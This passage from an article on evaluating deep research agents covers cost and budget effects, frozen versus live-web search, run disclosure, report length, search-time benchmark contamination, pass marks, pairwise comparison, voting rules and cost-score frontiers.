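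Another test in *DRBench Pro* gives a rough idea of where the 11.7 points came from. On 24 tasks, the judge graded both the material that the simple scaffold had collected and its final reports. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the material scored 49.4 for breadth and 54.8 for depth, or about 52 overall, while the reports scored 43.6. The scaffold could therefore have gained about 8 points by writing up everything it had already found. If the same is true of the tasks in the comparison with LangChain, fuller reports could account for up to 8 points of LangChain's lead, and the other 3 or 4 would have to come from finding more or better material.

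Longer reports and more searches both cost money, so budget probably explains much of LangChain's lead. But spending more doesn't guarantee a better report. On a task about the restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 used twice as many tokens as DeepSeek V4 Flash in the same simple scaffold and wrote a longer report (2,214 words against 1,372), but scored lower (29.2 against 45.5). *DRBench Pro* chose this single task to illustrate the point. Still, some of the lead may come from how LangChain's supervisor directs the extra searches.

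A cleaner test would run both scaffolds at several budgets and report the score at each. Comparing them only at a low budget would be unfair to LangChain, whose supervisor and sub-agents could do little with ten searches. If both ran only at their default settings, the comparison would favor the scaffold whose developer set higher limits. Someone choosing a scaffold needs results at both equal budgets and the recommended settings.

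Agents can differ greatly in cost. Across all 144 tasks in *DRBench Pro*, a report from OpenAI's o3 Deep Research cost an average of $2.13 in model calls, while one from DeepSeek V4 Flash in the simple scaffold cost just over one cent. Their average scores were 49.5 and 42.6. Users need to see costs as well as scores to decide for themselves whether 7 points are worth paying 170 times as much.

### Frozen collections and the live web

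Search results and web pages change over time, so two runs of the same agent a month apart may use different sources. When agents use different search providers, an agent with better search may outscore one with a better model.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by using a fixed set of documents. They started with the questions in BrowseComp and had OpenAI's o3 look for web pages that supported each known answer. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and finding others. The team then added distracting pages from ordinary web searches. The final collection has 100,195 documents for 830 questions.

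Because every agent searches the same documents, testers can change the search method without changing anything else. The table compares BM25, which matches keywords, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches texts by meaning.

| Model | Accuracy with keyword search | Accuracy with search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
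| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 score within a point of each other when they use the same search method. If GPT-4.1 had the better search method and Claude the worse one, GPT-4.1 would appear more than twice as accurate. Both models are now old, but newer agents could be misranked in the same way. Ben Avraham and colleagues don't name the search provider for any of DREAM's three agents, so unequal search may explain some of the gaps between them.

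Freezing the documents makes a test less realistic. Chen and colleagues had to drop about a third of the original questions, mostly because they couldn't gather or verify the evidence. To save money, they showed agents only the first 512 tokens of each search result. For 13.5 per cent of the questions, none of the key documents contained the answer in that opening. A frozen collection is probably a bigger problem for long reports, since an agent may look for a good source that nobody included. It also can't test whether an agent finds this week's news, which many LiveResearchBench tasks require.

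A much larger collection, such as the one in *FinanceHarness*, is closer to the real web. But Xiao and colleagues do not release theirs, so other researchers can't fully repeat the test.

Frozen collections are best for comparing models, scaffolds or search methods, where small differences matter and others may want to check them. The live web is better for choosing an agent to use. In a live test, running all the agents on the same days with the same search provider makes the comparison fairer, and saving the pages they read lets others check the results.

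### Dates, versions and failed runs

The date of a run matters most for questions about current events. *DRBench Pro* collected reports from the three commercial deep research agents in late July 2026 and from the other 13 systems in mid-August. This three-week gap makes little difference to a history of a restaurant chain, but in the TikTok compliance update, one agent could report a new deadline while another gives the old one only because it ran earlier.

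Open-source agents also change while keeping the same name, as LangChain's did when it stopped writing sections in parallel. A score for "LangChain Open Deep Research" means little unless it is reported with the code version, model and settings. LangChain's reports averaged 1,600 to 1,800 words on DREAM's datasets but 7,130 words in *DRBench Pro*.

The agents should also receive equal instructions. If all three of DREAM's agents had been explicitly asked for linked sources, Tongyi might have avoided its zeros for citations. The wording doesn't always have to be identical, though. Chen and colleagues gave one prompt to every model except Search-R1, which got the prompt its developers had used in training.

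Agents also crash, stop early or return an empty report. Suppose agent A fails on 10 of 100 tasks and averages 60 on the rest, while agent B finishes every task and averages 57. A wins 60 to 57 if the testers leave out its failures, but loses 54 to 57 if they count them as zero. Failures that a user would also run into should usually count as zero, but faults in the testers' own equipment should not. DREAM's paper doesn't report how many runs failed. On LiveResearchBench, the shortest report was 254 words for Tongyi and 352 for Smolagents, so a few runs may have ended early.

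Reporting only an agent's best run can hide its failures in other runs. In *InfiAgent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked several agents to read and summarise 80 papers, and repeated the test. InfiAgent, running on a small open model, summarised 67.1 papers on average, and Claude Code, running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, summarised 29.1. In their best runs, both agents summarised all 80.

### Scores copied from other papers

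Rerunning every rival agent is expensive, so developers often copy published scores. Yu and colleagues compare InfiAgent's score of 41.45 on DeepResearch Bench with those of larger commercial agents. They describe all the scores as "taken directly from the benchmark evaluation", so it is unclear whether they ran the other agents themselves. If they didn't, the agents may have searched different versions of the web, and different judges may have graded their reports.

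Scores copied from other studies are safer as a check on the general order of agents than as entries in a ranking, and *DRBench Pro* uses them as a check. OpenAI's agent beats Perplexity's on *DRBench Pro*, as it does in most of the earlier results the paper lists. One exception is the benchmark *Super Research*, where Perplexity's agent leads on coverage by 28.3 to 23.4. *DRBench Pro* warns that such studies differ in their tools, budgets and metrics, and often test different versions of a model under the same family name.

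### Report length

Smolagents wrote about twice as much as the other two agents in DREAM.

| Average words per report | DeepResearch Bench | LiveResearchBench | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1,628 | 1,792 | 1,763 |
| Smolagents | 3,092 | 3,009 | 3,735 |
| Tongyi | 1,431 | 1,505 | 1,436 |

Length probably helps most with key-information coverage, because a longer report is more likely to mention each essential fact and the metric doesn't penalize extra text. If doubling the length added 4 to 6 points, as in *RubricAtlas*, it would account for roughly half of Smolagents' 10-point lead over LangChain in coverage. This estimate is loose because the *RubricAtlas* figure comes from other agents and a different metric, and because an agent may write a longer report when it has found more information.

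Length is less likely to explain Smolagents' lead in factuality, because DREAM checks the 30 most important claims in a report, regardless of its length. Length also doesn't explain why LangChain scores 8 points higher than Tongyi for coverage, since LangChain's reports are only slightly longer.

Testers could set a common length, but agents don't follow such instructions exactly. *DRBench Pro* tested a 1,200-word target with seven models in its simple scaffold, on 24 tasks. Average lengths still ranged from 1,035 to 1,496 words. Qwen3.8 Max had written 2,252 words per report without the target. With it, its score fell from 49.1 to 43.3, and it lost first place to GLM 5.2, which scored 44.3. But GLM's reports were about 300 words longer than Qwen's, so the new ranking doesn't compare the two at equal length either. Gemma 4 31B wrote more to meet the target, and its score rose by 2 points.

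A limit on report length turns the comparison into a test of how well agents select and condense material. That suits readers who want a short briefing but not those who want everything on a topic. Publishing each report's length next to its score avoids favoring either kind of reader.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that searches the live web may find the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with six sets of medical questions, mainly using Tongyi Deep Research. It distinguishes search results that lead to benchmark-related websites, pages that contain the wording or source of a question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

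On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, Tongyi found the answer to 24 per cent of the questions in this way. On the other five sets, the figure was between 1 and 8 per cent. Google's agent also opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, MedQA.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 per cent. The highest figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. It seems to be the difference between Tongyi's accuracy on all 149 (24.8 per cent) and on those where no benchmark-related website came up (20.8 per cent). That comparison assumes both groups of questions were equally hard. On MedQA and MedMCQA, Tongyi did worse on the questions where such websites came up, perhaps because it searched longer when a question was difficult. On the Humanity's Last Exam set, Tongyi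 found explicit answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points. The true inflation on that set may therefore be smaller than 4 per cent, although the automatic check missed about one leaked answer in six on a set where people verified its results.

These figures don't apply directly to research reports, which have no single answer to copy. But an agent could find a benchmark's published criteria, a reference report, or the expert article behind the criteria. This is less of a risk with DREAM because its agent writes new checks for each task, although the tasks are public.

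Wang and colleagues recommend isolated search environments, published search logs, and private or newly generated questions. However, outsiders can't inspect private material for mistakes. Xiao and colleagues publish their questions but keep the criteria private and grade submissions themselves. For a public benchmark on the live web, blocking known benchmark sites and searching the logs for leaks is a reasonable minimum.

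### What a comparison should disclose

DREAM's paper gives the backbone models and report lengths, but no search provider, budget, run dates, code versions or number of failed runs for the three agents. Most of these take only a line each. A comparison of open-source agents should state:

- every model in each system, including any that only summarise web pages
- the version of the scaffold's code, and any changes to it
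- the full instructions, including any request for citations or a certain length
- the search provider or document collection, and any blocked websites
- the limits on searches, steps and cost, and how much each agent actually used
- the dates of the runs
- the number of runs per task, the number of failures, and how the failures were scored
- the average length of the reports
- which scores the testers produced themselves and which they copied
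- how often an agent came across the benchmark's own material, with search logs so that others can check

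## What can be reported beside or instead of one number?

### A profile with pass marks

The simplest alternative to a composite score is a profile, which lists an agent's score on each metric for each dataset. DREAM's six metrics and three datasets give 18 scores per agent. A profile shows an agent's weaknesses even if it is strong elsewhere, and readers can ignore metrics that don't matter to them.

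*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns 16 failures that people had noticed in AI research tools into eight separate metrics. One checks whether the answer to a debate question includes arguments on both sides. Copilot's research mode gave one-sided answers to 94.8 per cent of such questions. Another measures the share of statements with no support in the listed sources, which was 97.5 per cent in Perplexity's reports. Readers need different precautions against these two faults, and an average of the metrics would not show which one to expect. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the automated judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

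A benchmark can also report citation measures beside a main score. *Super Research* (2026) averages four metrics, including coverage and logical consistency, to get its main score. It measures citation health separately, with a penalty for reports that rely on a single source throughout, among other measures. Tongyi Deep Research has no citation scores, perhaps because its reports cited nothing, but it still ranks third of five deep research systems on the main score. Keeping the measures separate avoids having to assign a value to the missing citation scores, but a reader who looks only at the main score won't know they are missing.

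A pass mark prevents this by rejecting any agent that scores too low on an essential metric. Yu and colleagues provide a rationale when they say that a good report must be grounded in its sources, consistent across them and complete, all at once, which implies that wide coverage can't make up for invented facts.

Suppose a reader requires at least 50 for factuality and 10 for citation integrity. On all three of DREAM's datasets, Smolagents and Tongyi pass on factuality and fail on citation integrity, while LangChain does the reverse. The reader should reject all three agents, which a ranking would not show. The result can also depend on the dataset. If the factuality minimum were 45, LangChain would meet it on DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics but not on LiveResearchBench. Its average over all datasets, 44.64, would fall just short.

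Choosing a threshold is hard. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares research proposals from language models with human papers, requires as many citations as the average human paper in the same area. A few papers cite far more than the rest and pull up the average, so fewer than half of the human papers meet the requirement.

A pass mark also depends on how the score is measured. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found a gap in citation accuracy between a research agent and the same agent without its knowledge graph. The test checked each citation separately, so it failed citations that supported a claim only in combination. When the team judged all the citations for a claim together, on a sample of 20 cases, the two versions scored 90.5 and 90.4 per cent. A pass mark set between the original scores would have rejected one version because of the test's design.

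Chance matters most when a score is close to the pass mark. If LangChain's factuality scores on the 101 ResearchRubrics tasks had a standard deviation of 15, its average of 49.1 would have a 95 per cent interval of about ± 2.9, too wide to tell whether its true average is below 50. Running fewer tasks to save money adds to this uncertainty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes running only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier attempts solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44 to 70 per cent. This preserves rankings well, but a pass mark needs accurate scores, which smaller sets of tasks predict less reliably.

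Testers can apply the pass mark to each report instead of to the average, and publish the share that pass. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that can pay for information, did this for 76 research questions. GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher average than GPT-6.1 Sol (68.78 against 68.37), but Sol passed on 38 questions and Astra on 33. The difference could be due to chance, but users want to know how often a report will be good enough, and the share that pass is closer to that than the average is.

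Some metrics are too unreliable to be given a pass mark. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) warns against using its own relevance scores as thresholds, for example to filter papers in peer review, because the scores come from a single judge and disagree systematically with human reference lists. Pass marks are safer for checks that a person can repeat, such as whether a cited page supports a claim.

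### Comparing two reports directly

Readers can often say which of two reports they prefer even when they couldn't give either one a sensible mark out of 100. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) is a platform that collects such preferences. Two unnamed agents answer the same question, and the reader votes for one report, a tie or neither. A Bradley–Terry model then estimates a strength for each agent from the votes:

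Probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Seventeen students and researchers compared three agents on 176 questions. The open-source agent GPT Researcher came first with 1,135 points, followed by Perplexity's agent with 1,087 and the platform's own simple agent, whose score the team fixed at 1,000. If the points use the usual scale for such rankings, GPT Researcher would win about 57 per cent of decisive votes against Perplexity's agent.

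Readers also rated the steps each agent displayed as it worked. GPT Researcher came last, with 75 per cent positive votes against about 90 per cent for the other two, probably because its messages were vague. Votes need no rubric, but they are slow to collect and noisy. The readers agreed little with each other on four questions the team used to measure agreement.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare reports and combines its verdicts with checks of each report on its own. The paper gives the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumers. One estimates total demand up to 2050 under different assumptions, and the other describes separate groups of customers and what they might buy. Both could meet all the task's requirements, so scoring them separately would not show what a reader would gain from each.

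The benchmark has 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Six come from DeepResearch Bench, 22 from DeepResearch Bench II and 12 from ResearchRubrics. Nine systems each wrote one report per task, giving 360 reports and 1,440 pairs of reports on the same task. Language models drafted the criteria, mostly from the original rubrics, and three people reviewed them. Of the 1,099 criteria, 776 apply to single reports and 323 to pairs.

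For the single-report criteria, GPT-5.5 scores each report from 1 to 5, and the team converts the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. For most comparisons between reports, it first maps each report's claims and reasoning and finds the passages relevant to the criterion. It then chooses one of five verdicts, from clearly worse to clearly better, and repeats the judgment with the reports in the opposite order. If a doubtful claim could change a verdict, a second model checks it against the cited page and, if needed, other sources. An extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and degrees of preference converts the verdicts into scores. Each report's score is its expected result against the other reports on the task.

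Responsiveness, meaning whether the report does what the task asks, comes entirely from single-report checks. Reasoning and synthesis come entirely from comparisons, readability almost entirely so, and evidence from both. Insight is the average of reasoning and synthesis, and the total is:

Total = 0.3 × responsiveness + 0.3 × evidence + 0.2 × insight + 0.2 × readability

| System | Total | Responsiveness | Evidence | Reasoning | Synthesis | Readability |
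|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | **83.08** | 93.07 | **86.09** | 74.83 | 73.74 | 72.35 |
| LongCat | 82.62 | **93.59** | 83.60 | **82.64** | **78.79** | 66.61 |
| Kimi | 78.86 | 90.88 | 76.55 | 70.19 | 67.04 | **74.52** |
| Claude | 66.93 | 86.74 | 69.58 | 52.03 | 57.61 | 45.33 |
| MiniMax | 64.46 | 84.41 | 60.85 | 47.33 | 46.19 | 57.63 |
| GPT Researcher | 58.96 | 78.86 | 59.11 | 36.35 | 46.75 | 46.30 |
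| DuMate | 56.06 | 82.92 | 50.24 | 35.08 | 37.93 | 44.05 |
| Gemini | 51.22 | 81.25 | 46.11 | 35.51 | 27.73 | 33.42 |
| Qwen | 38.45 | 70.18 | 39.60 | 16.05 | 14.22 | 12.44 |

ChatGPT and LongCat nearly tie overall, but LongCat leads by 7.81 points in reasoning and trails by 5.74 in readability. Moving four percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put LongCat first. The separate scores are much more useful than the total for someone choosing between the two.

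Eight of the paper's nine authors are affiliated with Meituan, which makes LongCat, and four of them also worked on LongCat's technical report. To check the method, a member of the project team compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which systems wrote them. The method matched 69 of that person's preferences (86 per cent). Giving GPT-5.5 both reports and asking for a verdict matched 67, so the method may add little to the overall choice. The methods of the three original benchmarks matched 51. All these figures measure agreement with one person. Agreement was lowest on evidence, which has 30 per cent of the weight, at 59 per cent.

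The reviewer also judged an earlier set of reports from seven systems, in which LongCat scored only 68.77 overall and 32.99 for readability. Five of the other six systems have the same responsiveness scores in both sets. This suggests their reports stayed the same, while better ones replaced LongCat's. The human check therefore provides little evidence about the reports behind LongCat's near-tie with ChatGPT.

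The two sets also show that an agent's score from comparisons depends on which other agents it is compared with. Kimi's readability score fell from 80.08 to 74.52, although its reports had apparently not changed.

Changing the judge can change the systems' ranking. On 20 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked four systems in the same order as GPT-5.5, but the correlation between GPT-5.5's ranking and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 0.4. GPT-5.5 ranked LongCat third, while Gemini ranked it first. Gemini is probably the less reliable judge, since its verdict flipped in 15 per cent of cases when the order of the reports was swapped, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.5.

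Comparisons seem better at detecting improvements. Wu and colleagues had a model make planned changes to 40 reports, and people confirmed whether each change made the report better, worse or neither. The full method detected 32 of 40 improvements, RACE detected 12, and a version that scored every criterion on single reports detected 6. However, the full method missed about half of the changes that made reports worse, and the team chose the cut-offs for all the methods using the same reports.

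The main drawback of comparing systems in pairs is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Nine systems make 36 pairs per task, and 18 would make 153. In a simulation, comparing a new system with two existing systems per task instead of six cut the extra tokens by 64 per cent and changed the new system's score by 0.3 points on average. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but not for ranking systems with similar scores. LongCat and Claude, whose scores were half a point apart in the earlier set, got their correct rank only about three times in four.

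### Ranking by vote

Evaluators can also count each metric or task as a vote between two systems. A system that beats every other system in these head-to-head votes is a Condorcet winner, as Smolagents is in DREAM's averages.

Other voting rules can produce a different winner. In an example from *Vote'n'Rank*, four systems rank in the orders ABCD, ACDB, BDCA, CBDA and DBCA on five tasks.

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
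|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | A | 2 first places |
| Borda (3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third) | B | 9 points |
| Threshold (fewest last places) | C | No last places |
| Condorcet (beats each rival on most tasks) | B | Beats A, C and D by 3 to 2 |

Plurality suits a reader who wants an agent that is often the best, and the threshold rule suits a reader who wants to avoid the worst. Borda tends to favor a system that is good at nearly everything, but the result depends on which systems are compared. Suppose X beats Y on three metrics and loses on two. With only these two systems, X wins by 3 points to 2. If a third system, Z, comes last on the three metrics where X beats Y and falls between Y and X on the other two, Y beats X by 7 points to 6.

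| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on each of three metrics | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points on each of two metrics | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | **7** | 2 |

Y now wins under Borda, although no score of X or Y has changed. X is still the Condorcet winner, because it beats both Y and Z on three of the five metrics. A developer could exploit Borda by submitting a weak system that ranks between its own agent and a rival on the metrics where its own agent is ahead.

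*Vote'n'Rank* measured how often this happens on GLUE, a language benchmark with 30 ranked systems. The team started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often a new system affected the ranking of the first two. The average was 8.0 times with Borda, 2.8 with Copeland's rule and zero with the plain mean. Copeland's rule ranks systems by their head-to-head wins minus losses, so a Condorcet winner always comes first.

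Head-to-head voting may not produce a Condorcet winner, as *Vote'n'Rank* found on SuperGLUE when all tasks had equal weight. In a three-system example from Colombo and colleagues, B beats A and C beats B, but A and C tie. With only six metrics, one near-tie can also decide the result.

Voting has the advantage that it can skip missing scores. If DREAM marked domain authoritativeness as not applicable for Smolagents, Smolagents would beat LangChain by four metrics to one, and nobody would have to decide whether a missing score counts as zero. Readers would still need to know why the score is missing.

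### A composite with its sensitivity

Readers who get only a profile will usually rank the agents anyway, as Ben Avraham and colleagues did with DREAM's profile. Ranking by a stated rule is better than ranking by an unstated one, which is a good argument for publishing a composite beside the profile, as long as readers can see how easily the composite's ranking changes.

Testers can report the share of reasonable weightings under which each system wins. To estimate it, they can draw thousands of random sets of weights within stated limits, recalculate the composite score for each set and count how often each system wins. The table gives these shares for DREAM's averages when every permitted set of weights is equally likely.

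| Permitted weights | LangChain wins | Smolagents wins |
|---|---|---|
| Any weights for the six metrics | 70% | 30% |
| At least 5 per cent for each metric | 83% | 17% |
| At least 10 per cent for each metric | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Any weights for the four groups, with the three source metrics averaged first | 41% | 59% |
| Any weights for five metrics, without domain authoritativeness | 10% | 90% |

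Tongyi never wins, and the choice between the other two agents depends on which weightings count as reasonable. Even a neutral-sounding minimum weight of 10 per cent practically guarantees that LangChain wins, because domain authoritativeness then always has enough weight to decide the result. Testers should therefore set the limits before they see the scores, and explain their choice. If LangChain wins under 70 per cent of the weightings, that doesn't mean there is a 70 per cent chance that it is the better agent for a particular reader, who may have firm priorities.

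ChatGPT leads LongCat by 0.46 points on *CompareDR*'s total, which has four parts. LongCat would score higher under about 41 per cent of all possible weightings of those parts, and that percentage describes how the two compare better than the lead does.

Testers can also count reversals, leaving out near-ties as *DRBench Pro* does. It raised and lowered each of four settings in turn, and six of the eight changes reversed only near-ties. For a composite, testers would count the reversals caused by changing the weights, the normalisation and the list of metrics. Repeating the count on random samples of the tasks would also help, since the shares in the table treat DREAM's averages as exact.

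### Scores against cost

A composite could include cost, but then somebody has to decide how many points a dollar is worth. A chart of score against cost leaves that decision to the reader. The systems worth considering are those on the Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as good on both score and cost and better on at least one. These four systems from *DRBench Pro* illustrate the frontier.

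| System | Cost of model calls per report | Score | On the frontier of these four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in a simple scaffold | $0.0125 | 42.6 | Yes |
| Qwen Deep Research | $0.21 | 35.2 | No |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | $0.56 | 46.1 | Yes |
| o3 Deep Research | $2.13 | 49.5 | Yes |

Qwen can be ruled out because DeepSeek V4 Flash is cheaper and scores higher. Each extra point costs about 16 cents when moving from DeepSeek to Perplexity and about 46 cents from Perplexity to o3. Someone who needs hundreds of routine reports might choose DeepSeek, but the two-dollar difference hardly matters for a single important report.

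The frontier has every weakness of the score on its vertical axis, so a reader may need a separate chart for citations or factuality. The frontier also depends on what counts as cost. *Agent Money Benchmark* includes both model running costs and the fees agents paid for data. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) draws separate frontiers for cost and time. On the cost frontier, DR Tulu is the cheapest and least accurate system, and o3 Deep Research is the most expensive and most accurate. Of these two, only o3 Deep Research is also on the time frontier.

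None of these figures includes the reader's time. A report from Google's agent in 2025 contained about 137 citations, and checking them at two minutes each would take more than four and a half hours. An agent that costs two dollars more per report could easily be cheaper overall if its citations needed less checking.
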